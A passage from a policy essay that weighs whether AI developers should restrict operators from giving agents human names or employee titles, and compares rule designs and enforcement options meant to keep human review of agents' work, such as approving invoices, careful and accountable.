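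But Anthropic was studying its own workplace. At a customer's office, it might see the agent's memo but not whether the manager opened the invoice, and many operators would object to a supplier watching their managers work. A developer's view across many customers is a good reason to run experiments with willing ones and publish the results, but a much weaker reason to ban a practice before anyone has tested it.

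### Who pays for a missed error

Operators don't bear all the harm, so they may check less than they should. Suppose more careful checking would cost a firm $40,000 a year, save it $30,000 in bad payments, and save suppliers and other outsiders $25,000. The firm would lose $10,000, though the firm and outsiders together would gain $15,000.

Liability law exists partly to correct this. If the outsiders could recover their $25,000, the firm would find the checking worthwhile. A supplier notices an unpaid bill and can sue, but a job applicant whom an agent wrongly ranked last is in a worse position, because a disclosure that the firm used AI doesn't reveal that the recruiter approved the list in ten seconds. The case for a developer's rule is therefore stronger for recruitment than for accounts payable, where most losses fall on the firm or on businesses that will notice them.

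### Writers who object to AI colleagues

Several well-known writers oppose presenting AI as a person, but only some of them are concerned with supervision at work.

In the 2022 book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that computers make poor "teammates" because they can't take responsibility as people do, and that designers should build powerful tools that leave people in control. Many of the examples come from work settings, including aviation and control rooms. The advice is mostly about how a system operates, so a firm could follow nearly all of it and still name its agent after a real person, such as Heath Ledger.

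Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, similarly argued in the 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* that treating robots as people leads us to put responsibility in the wrong place, and that companies shouldn't build or market them as our peers. Bryson also helped write a set of British principles for robotics, which state that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. This is relevant to the manager who says a mistake is "on the technology", but Bryson was writing about responsibility in general and didn't test how carefully anyone checks.

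The late philosopher Daniel Dennett worried instead about AI systems that can pass for real people. In a 2023 essay quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted to outlaw making them. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces a passage in which Dennett explains that democracy depends on informed consent, which such systems could destroy by distracting and confusing people. An agent that everyone in the finance department knows is software isn't counterfeit in this sense.

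In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a person". His "central worry", in a passage that Willison quotes, is that people will believe in the illusion of AI consciousness strongly enough to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants AI that presents itself only as AI and doesn't claim to have feelings. Heath Ledger could meet both requirements and keep its name, job title and monthly reviews.

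In *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own*, Pavel Samsonov (2026), who writes a newsletter about product design, applies the objection to offices and to Anthropic. He argues that people who think of Claude as a colleague stop asking how it reached an answer. A document then passes through several people before someone questions it and is told, "I don't know, Claude wrote it." The most alarming example is a US military analyst who sent out an AI-generated report without checking its claim that a Chinese ship bound for Iran was carrying nuclear materials.

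That case shows how far an unchecked error can spread, but nothing in Samsonov's account suggests that the analyst thought of the AI as a colleague. Samsonov also attributes Claude's popularity to its human name without ruling out other explanations, such as the success of Claude Code, so the argument about the name is weaker than the argument about responsibility.

### The case for leaving it to operators

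An operator knows its own staff. BNY's managers noticed that their reviewers were rejecting things needlessly, which no developer would have seen from outside. The operator is also responsible for the result, so it has a reason to choose a framing that works. Kropp's advice to firms reflects a similar view.

This argument assumes that firms learn from their mistakes, but a firm may never see the errors its reviewers miss. The executive who decides to announce an "AI employee" also probably doesn't read its invoices. Local knowledge is a good reason to let firms choose how to supervise, provided they sometimes measure whether the supervision works.

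A second objection is that nobody has deceived the reviewer. A manager who knows that Heath Ledger is software can decide how much to trust it, and a rule to protect them from a job title looks condescending. Yet the drivers who used "AutonoDrive" showed that knowing the truth isn't always enough. The manager's consent also matters less when someone else may be harmed, since a recruiter, for example, can't accept a risk on behalf of the applicants.

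Restrictions on branding also raise the issue of commercial speech. An operator couldn't use Tesla's free-speech argument against Anthropic, because the American constitution restrains governments, not private suppliers. It could still object that a software company shouldn't edit its customers' job descriptions, any more than a phone company should decide how they answer the phone. OpenAI's ban on claiming credentials for an AI already restricts some speech, but it covers false claims, whereas "our new AI employee" is closer to a figure of speech that everybody understands.

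In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gives operators wide freedom because it expects AI to become a foundational technology like "basic internet infrastructure" and wants to avoid being paternalistic. It imposes rules that nobody can override only when it thinks they are necessary across the broad range of people who use its models. In its later account of the Spec, OpenAI adds that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

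Those are good reasons for a company with a large share of the market to be modest. But they concern how a model should treat instructions, and OpenAI describes its usage policies as a separate layer that covers how people use the product. A narrow contractual rule about high-stakes review would be consistent with those reasons. A general ban on human names would be much harder to defend, since most operators who give their agents human names aren't relying on a reviewer.

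### Contract or law?

Dennett wanted legislation, and there is a case for leaving names and titles to public authorities as well. A law could bind every developer, including those whose models run on operators' own computers. It could also cover the developers' own products. Regulators can demand records and question witnesses, and a company that disagrees can appeal, as Tesla did.

Contracts can restrict branding faster than regulation can. The dispute over the name "Autopilot" took years, while a developer can rewrite its policy in weeks. But the developer can drop a rule just as quickly, and an operator that thinks the developer has misread its product may have no independent body to appeal to. Speed matters most when the harm is serious and well understood, which isn't yet true of the harm from giving agents job titles.

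Consumer law is a poor substitute because the reviewer isn't a consumer and usually hasn't been misled. Professional and financial regulators are better placed, and they can act without deciding which agent names are acceptable. A body that licenses accountants can discipline an accountant who signs accounts without reading them, and a banking supervisor can inspect a bank's payment checks and talk to the people who perform them.

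This still leaves gaps. A manager who approves invoices at a private firm may hold no professional licence, and the firm may not be subject to any financial supervisor. If only the firm loses money, the gap may be acceptable, since companies often make bad decisions about their own money without a supplier intervening. A gap in recruitment or credit is more serious, and a developer's contract could help there until the law covers these cases.

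### Developers sell AI coworkers too

The developers that would write a restriction use much of the language it might restrict. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for businesses to build and manage agents. In its announcement (OpenAI, 2026), the company invites teams to "hire AI coworkers", compares setting them up to onboarding staff, and promises "dependable teammates". Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, also spoke of "agents as teammates" in Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026).

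In September OpenAI went further with "dots", assistants that keep working in the background. Users can name their dots and choose their shape (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*). The characters OpenAI showed included Todd and Alfred, according to a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report (InternetUA, 2026, *Милі персонажі від OpenAI, Meta та Anthropic*). The summary quotes branding consultant Allen Adamson, who thinks people don't fear things they have named.

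Dots are for offices as well as homes. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section on "specialist dots" for organisations. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, says dots are now on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise. They can take on "ongoing responsibilities", wording that would suit a job description.

Anthropic's language is similar. Its *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) says that Claude can join the messaging service Slack "as a team member" and compares using it to working with "a teammate". In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, Todorova (2026) writes that people can tag Claude "the way you would a colleague". Anthropic also sells an office agent called Cowork. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) likens using it to "leaving messages for a coworker". In Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026), Scott White, who leads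 the company's business products, described Claude's move from assistant to "full collaborator".

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, add-ons let Claude show up "as a specialist from day one". Although this phrase doesn't mention colleagues, it may be the most likely to discourage checking, because it describes the agent as a specialist on its first day, when a sensible manager would check it most closely.

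Both companies combine this marketing with real controls. Forlini reports that Dots ask before they permanently delete data or install software. Anthropic warns Cowork users that Claude may misinterpret instructions and delete files. Claude Tag logs what Claude did and who requested each task. This log is a good start on accountability, but it would be more useful to a reviewer's employer if it also recorded who checked the result.

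### A rule for operators alone

Developers compete with some of the businesses that would have to follow their rules. OpenAI's partners on Frontier include Harvey, which sells AI for legal work, and Sierra and Decagon, which sell customer service agents. OpenAI supplies its own agents on the same platform, which Fortune (2026) called an apparent bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise". *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes September launches in which OpenAI sold its own office software while inviting startups to build businesses inside ChatGPT. Anthropic's Cowork can turn a pile of receipts into an expense spreadsheet, and Fortune (2026) covered its launch as a threat to startups.

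Suppose a startup builds an invoice agent on Claude, and Anthropic forbids operators to describe agents as coworkers. The startup has to advertise an "invoice processing tool", while its customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic, which advertises a "teammate". Even if the word wins few sales, the startup would reasonably feel cheated. The rule would also fail to achieve its purpose, because a manager who is less careful with an AI coworker will be less careful whichever company supplied it.

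Whether such a rule would be lawful depends largely on the developer's market power. Competition law in the EU and the United States doesn't generally require a company to follow the terms it sets for customers. This changes if the company is dominant, and the closest precedent is a French case against Apple. From 2021 Apple made other companies' apps ask users for permission before tracking them across apps and websites. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over this in March 2025. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to how Apple pursued it, including its more lenient treatment of its own apps.

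A startup would have trouble making the same case against Anthropic or OpenAI today. Some customers, such as the bank BNY, can switch suppliers, which makes it harder to show that either company is dominant. A small company that has built everything around one model may be more dependent, and German law gives dependent businesses some protection even when the supplier isn't dominant. If developers all adopted the same rule, operators couldn't avoid it by switching, but an agreement between competitors would attract separate scrutiny, even if each of them were small.

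The simplest way for a developer to avoid the problem is to follow its own rule. OpenAI has previously held its own product to a stricter standard than operators' products. In its October 2025 Spec, it made extra commitments on transparency and safety information for ChatGPT, which it encourages but doesn't require operators to follow.

The conflict of interest may be more likely to keep a developer from making a rule than to distort a rule it makes. If a developer announced that the word "teammate" makes people careless, it would have to rewrite its own product pages and would give useful evidence to anyone suing over an error made by one of its agents. A developer's silence therefore doesn't show that it has weighed the evidence and found no problem.

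### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

If a large replication found that the "employee" label made no difference to checking, even at firms with agents on their organization charts, the argument that the label undermines a developer's safeguard would fail. Bryson and Shneiderman could still object that the label obscures who is responsible. Dennett and Suleyman would have no reason to change their minds, because their concerns were not about checking.

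If the label doubled the number of errors managers missed, it would be hard to argue that operators know best, since they had adopted it without noticing the damage. But someone who believes a firm is entitled to run its own accounts badly could still oppose a rule about invoices. A better experiment wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because it is about values. The same person would find it harder to oppose a rule about job applicants, who never agreed to take the risk.

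Researchers could also find out how much of the loss falls on outsiders, and whether developers can detect poor review from the data they hold. But they can't determine who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is limited. OpenAI's preference for operator freedom puts that burden on whoever wants a restriction. A developer that treats human review as an essential safeguard might reasonably put the burden on the operator instead, at least where a missed error could make a stranger lose a job or a loan.

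## What rule could a developer write and enforce?

A developer that wanted to limit personas would need a rule that covers the AI agent Heath Ledger, whose packets a manager approves, but not video game characters. It would also need a way to find out who breaks the rule. The options range from a list of forbidden words to advice that operators can ignore.

Four invented agents make useful test cases. Maya answers customers' questions for an online shop, and the shop tells them that Maya is an AI. Heath Ledger appears on the finance team's organisation chart and prepares payments. A vendor sells a coding agent as an "AI engineer", and a programmer at the client accepts or rejects each change it writes. Dr Crane is a physician and murder suspect in a detective game.

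### A list of banned words and names

> An operator may not give an agent a human name, or describe it as an employee, colleague, coworker, teammate or hire.

Operators would know in advance what this clause forbids, and a program could search system prompts for most of those things. But the clause would cover Maya and Dr Crane as well as Heath Ledger, although nobody has to approve what Maya and Dr Crane do. It would also miss the "AI engineer" unless the developer banned job titles too.

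The firm could rename Heath Ledger "HL-1", call it a "digital associate" and keep its supervisor and monthly reviews. The manager's job would not change. If the developer then banned "associate", the firm could pick another word.

OpenAI already keeps a very short list of this kind. Its *Design Guidelines* bar operators from using "GPT" in the name of an app, product or company, and from putting a model's name in an app's title, because OpenAI worries that this confuses people. Operators may still state accurately which model a product uses. The list is manageable because OpenAI coined the names it protects, whereas a list of human names would never be complete.

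### A ban on misleading presentation

> An operator may not present an agent in a way that would lead a reasonable person to overestimate its abilities, or to think that it holds a professional qualification or is itself accountable for its work. Clearly fictional characters are exempt.

This rule would extend OpenAI's existing ban on claiming credentials for an AI. Its wording has a precedent in OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which forbid any "statement or design choice" that could reasonably lead people to think OpenAI made or endorsed an app. "Design choice" is useful because a persona can mislead through a face or a voice as well as a title.

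Maya would comply. Dr Crane would need the exemption, because a literal reader could object that the character claims to be a doctor. Whether the "AI engineer" complied would depend on its sales page, where the business could fairly promise faster coding but not code that needs no review.

Heath Ledger is the hardest case. Putting the agent on an organization chart isn't a statement that it answers for its own mistakes, but some managers seem to conclude that it does, and monthly performance reviews encourage that conclusion. Sensible people at the developer could disagree about whether the firm had broken the rule, so the firm couldn't predict the developer's decision.

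The firm could most easily comply in form only by adding a disclaimer, such as a sentence on page 40 of its staff handbook saying that Heath Ledger is software and that staff remain responsible. The developer could require the disclaimer to appear wherever the misleading claim does. Even that might not be enough, because drivers supervised "AutonoDrive" less closely even though they knew they had to pay attention.

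### Showing who is accountable

> Wherever a person approves an agent's work, the operator must show that person's name, state that they are accountable for the decision, and list anything the agent could not verify.

This clause regulates the approval screen and doesn't restrict the persona. Heath Ledger could keep its name, but the manager would see something like "Dana Ortiz, you are accountable for this payment. Not verified: the vendor's new bank details." The programmer reviewing the "AI engineer" would see a similar notice. Maya would be unaffected unless someone had to approve its refunds. Dr Crane wouldn't need an exemption, because its role as a suspect involves no approvals.

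Experiments give more support to the list of unverified details than to the name, whose effect on checking has not been measured. The name does at least make clear who is responsible for the payment.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a related rule for its own agents. Since 13 November, people who use "dots" and similar features have been responsible for oversight appropriate to the task, including reviewing what the agent does. But the terms don't require a firm to tell people about that responsibility when they give approval.

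A firm could technically comply by printing the finance director's name on every packet while an assistant clicked "approve", or by putting the notice in small grey type. The developer could require the name of the person who clicks, but would find it much harder to stop that person from ignoring a notice they see many times a day.

When a vendor's clients run the approval screens, the vendor would have to pass the duty on to them. OpenAI already does this for synthetic voices. A customer who creates one with its Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and require its own users to follow the same rule.

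### Stricter rules where more is at stake

> This rule applies when an agent prepares or takes an action that moves more than $10,000, seriously affects a person's rights or livelihood, or would be hard to undo. At approval, the operator must show who is accountable. The operator must not present the agent as answerable for its own work, and must test its reviewers twice a year with planted errors.

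This rule would apply to Heath Ledger whenever it prepared a large payment. It would also apply to the "AI engineer" if the agent's changes went straight into a hospital's live systems, but probably not if the agent adjusted the layout of a website. It would not apply to Maya or Dr Crane.

Developers already restrict money transfers in their public directories of add-ons, which connect a model to outside software. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* bar listed add-ons from executing them, and Anthropic has a similar restriction. Heath Ledger prepares payments but doesn't release them, so a rule meant to protect its reviewer has to cover preparation as well.

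Firms will be tempted to evade any threshold. The firm could ask a supplier to split a $24,000 invoice into three of $8,000, though the developer could respond by adding up all payments to one supplier in a month. The firm might also describe everything Heath Ledger writes as a draft. Anthropic currently excludes internal drafting and analysis from its high-risk requirements if the output isn't the final recommendation, and a developer that copied this exclusion carelessly would exempt most finance agents.

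The planted errors are the only part of these clauses that would measure vigilance directly. But the firm would set its own test, so it could plant an obvious error and report that every manager had caught it. The developer could supply sample errors of varying difficulty and ask how many were missed as well as how many tests were run.

### Advice and safe defaults

> We recommend a functional name for any agent whose work a person must approve. By default, our tools for building agents will show the approver's name and list unverified details. Operators may change these settings.

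No operator could break this rule, so it would place almost no burden on Maya or Dr Crane. It could still affect Heath Ledger and the "AI engineer", because busy firms often keep the default settings. A firm that had built its own approval screen would receive only the advice.

A developer can enforce some defaults instead of only recommending them. Under Anthropic's rules for listed add-ons, Claude can use a read-only tool without asking each time, but it always asks the user before using one marked as able to modify or delete data. This protection works whatever the agent is called. It also gives people more requests to approve, so a developer should reserve it for actions that need careful review.

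### The designs compared

| Design | Maya | Heath Ledger | "AI engineer" | Dr Crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned words and names | Must change its name | Must change its name and description | Not covered | Must change its name |
| Ban on misleading presentation | Complies | Arguable | Depends on the sales page | Exempt as fiction |
| Accountable person shown | Covered only if someone approves its actions | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
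| Stricter high-stakes rules | Not covered | Covered for large payments | Depends on what its code controls | Not covered |
| Advice and defaults | Little effect | Affected unless the firm changes the settings | Affected unless the client changes the settings | Little effect |

Two of the binding designs, the accountable-person duty and the high-stakes rules, cover the finance agent but not the game. Neither needs an exemption for fiction, because both depend on what the agent does rather than what it is called. The high-stakes rules would apply to fewer businesses, but the developer would have to justify which uses it counted as high-stakes.

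### How developers already police names

AI developers already protect their own brands. In May 2023 a firm acting for OpenAI wrote to SiteGPT to object to the "GPT" in its name and suggest describing the product as "Powered by GPT-3", according to DomainGang's *OpenAI is sending “Cease & Desist” letters to providers of #ChatGPT services*. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* likewise lets a business put "Powered by Claude" after its own agent's name but doesn't let it call the product "Claude Code". That guidance would still allow a business to name its agent after a real person, as in "Heath Ledger Powered by Claude".

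Anthropic has enforced its naming rights against a popular agent. The open-source assistant Clawdbot became Moltbot in January 2026 after Anthropic emailed its creator about trademark concerns, according to Business Today's *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot* (2026). It later became OpenClaw, which *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026) describes as "a digital employee". Anthropic objected to a name that sounded like Claude, and changing it did nothing to discourage describing the agent as an employee.

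An operator that resists can hold out much longer. Axios' *Anthropic sues AI security firm Abnormal over logo* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Abnormal AI to change its logo soon after a rebranding in 2025, sent a formal demand in November and sued on 1 July 2026. Abnormal's chief executive expects the company to spend more than $10 million with Anthropic this year, so Anthropic was evidently willing to confront a large customer. But it was protecting its own trademark, and the logo was public. If it objected to a job title on a private chart, it could rely only on its contract.

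Unlike trademarks, contracts can protect words nobody owns. The US trademark office has refused to register "GPT", according to Notebookcheck, although GleanMark's *GPT Trademark* still lists an application as pending. Either way, OpenAI can hold businesses to naming rules they have agreed to follow.

Other companies also help trademark owners enforce their rights. In a forum post, *Requesting Permission to Use “GPT” in Mobile App Name*, an app maker complained that Apple and Google required proof of permission before they would review an app called "GPT Assistant" for their stores. App stores are unlikely to check whether a firm's invoice agent has a misleading job description.

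### Listed apps and banned personas

Directories give developers more control by letting them inspect products before the public uses them. OpenAI requires publishers of add-ons to verify their identity and use clear, accurate names, and can remove those that break its rules. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and selects some for a closer review, in which people test every tool. Such checks could help catch impersonation. VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that 23 add-ons on ClawHub, a directory for OpenClaw, used official-looking names to pass as trusted ones.

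This review usually doesn't cover a firm's internal agents. OpenAI tells businesses to submit an add-on only if they want it to be public, and to use a custom connection otherwise. Anthropic doesn't review the connections that customers add themselves. The finance department has no reason to list its invoice agent publicly, so a rule that applied only to directories wouldn't cover it.

OpenAI's experience with custom chatbots, which it calls GPTs, suggests that even public personas are hard to police. When it opened a store for them in January 2024, it banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Users broke the rule within two days with bots such as "Korean Girlfriend" and "Virtual Sweetheart", according to The Decoder. An OpenAI spokesperson told Al-Sibai that the company removes such bots "as we see them" (*OpenAI Failing to Destroy Contraband AI Girlfriends Flooding GPT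 Store*).

*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) tested 1,000 GPTs and also found policy violations, including a gambling bot named "Slot Machine Scout". These products had revealing names and were listed on OpenAI's website. A business agent with a misleading role might not have a revealing name or be listed there.

OpenAI did act against a prominent persona that month. It banned Dean.bot, which imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for breaking its rules on political campaigning, according to *OpenAI Bans Custom GPT Dean.bot for Violating Political Generative AI Chatbot Rules* (2024). The AI company Delphi had built the bot for a political group that wanted it to answer voters' questions on a website, so it was far easier to find than an agent used by only twelve accountants.

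### What a developer can see

When a firm uses a model directly, the developer's software could spot a system prompt such as "You are Heath Ledger, accounts payable specialist". The developer normally can't see the firm's organisation chart, a sales page that a vendor shows only to clients, or the screen on which a manager approves a payment. A firm could leave the name out of the prompt and add it to the agent's messages after the model has written them.

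Developers don't keep everything they receive, either. Anthropic normally deletes what businesses send through its programming interface, and the model's replies, within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. If an employee complained in March about how the firm set up its agent in January, the January prompt might be gone. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after answering, according to its *API and data retention*.

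Zero retention doesn't rule out automated checks. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that sort text by whether it seems to break a rule. It also makes exceptions to zero retention to combat misuse. It could therefore check a system prompt as it arrived. But Anthropic keeps chats that its classifiers flag as violations for up to two years. If it treated flagged personas the same way, a false alarm about a job title could leave a firm's confidential invoices on Anthropic's servers long after they would normally have been deleted.

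Anthropic introduced separate retention rules on 9 June 2026 for what it calls "Mythos-class" models and future models with similar capabilities. These rules affect organisations that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's terms for other models did not change, so an invoice agent built on a smaller model would be as hard to inspect as before.

Many businesses reach a model through a reseller such as AWS, Amazon's cloud company, which offers several developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS acknowledges that each developer's usage policy still applies there, but the developer may not see the prompts and answers. For at least some models, AWS may retain them but doesn't share them with the developer, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

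Customers value that separation. In June, InfoQ (2026) reported on objections to Anthropic getting access to data from its Fable 5 model on Bedrock. The cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that without a neutral intermediary, Bedrock was just "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Businesses that object to a developer looking for serious misuse would probably object even more if it were looking for job titles. The developer could ask AWS to run the check and report only confirmed breaches, but AWS would have to agree.

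If a developer lets operators download a model's weights, it would learn that one had broken the licence only from an advertisement, a complaint or a leaked screenshot, and it might have to sue to enforce the licence.

### Enforcement step by step

A workable system would ask operators for a little information at the start, so that the developer didn't have to guess from names. For a rule limited to high-stakes agents, it might work like this:

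1. The operator declares that its agent can prepare payments or take other listed actions, and enters the role of the person who must approve them.
2. The developer's software looks for agents with such tools but no declared reviewer. Staff, customers and competitors can also report problems.
3. The developer asks the operator for a screenshot of the approval screen, any sales material and its latest test results.
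4. A person at the developer reads the evidence and decides whether the operator has broken the rule.
5. The developer sends a warning with a deadline, and limits or suspends access if the operator doesn't fix the problem.
6. The operator can appeal, preferably to someone who didn't make the original decision.

Developers already have much of what they need to enforce such a rule. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes automated detection, user reports, human review, warnings, account restrictions and appeals. Anthropic can also slow a customer's access without cutting it off. Suspending a payments agent overnight could leave suppliers unpaid, so giving the business a deadline to comply makes sense unless the danger is immediate.

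Checking an agent's tools before its name would prevent many false alarms. Suppose a developer scans 100,000 agents, of which 2,000 break the rule. Its software catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives 1,800 correct flags and 4,900 wrong ones, so almost three in four flags are wrong. If the developer first set aside every agent that can't take a listed action, leaving 4,000 agents that include all the offenders, the same software would make 1,800 correct flags and 100 wrong ones.

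Traffic might expose some false declarations. If one manager is the declared reviewer for 4,000 packets in an eight-hour day, the manager has about seven seconds for each. The developer could ask how the firm expects anyone to check them at that rate, without watching the manager or reading the invoices. A firm could evade this by declaring "finance team" as the reviewer, so the form should also require the number of people who share the work.

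The developer should also publish data on how it enforces the rule. OpenAI's moderation data for the EU already cover its catalogue of GPTs and group its actions by type of violation and method of detection, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. A developer with a persona rule could add a category for violations of it and report how many appeals succeeded. Operators could then see whether the rule was catching carelessly designed payment systems or mostly inconveniencing shopkeepers.

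### What the model could do under a persona

A developer could also train the model to help the person who reviews its work, whatever persona it has. Heath Ledger might write at the top of each packet: "I matched the total to the purchase order. I could not confirm the new bank details. Dana Ortiz must approve this before payment." The agent could keep its name and friendly tone. If the operator hadn't supplied a reviewer, the agent could ask for one before preparing a payment.

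The model would need to know when the rule applies. Its tools are a better guide than its name, because an agent that can schedule real payments isn't just playing a character. When playing Dr Crane, the model could lie about an alibi without listing unverified claims, but as the "AI engineer" it would report which tests it hadn't run. If Maya only answered questions about deliveries, it wouldn't need to name an approver, but it should still say when it couldn't find an order.

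This has limits because the model has no information on whether Dana Ortiz reads the packets, and the firm's software could remove the warning before it reached her screen. A model's account of what it has checked can also be wrong, and the warnings would help only if they were specific to each invoice.

Still, trained behaviour would work even where the developer can't inspect how the model is used, such as through a reseller, under zero data retention or on a firm's own computers. An operator with downloadable weights could retrain the model to drop the warnings, but most finance departments would have little reason to pay for that.
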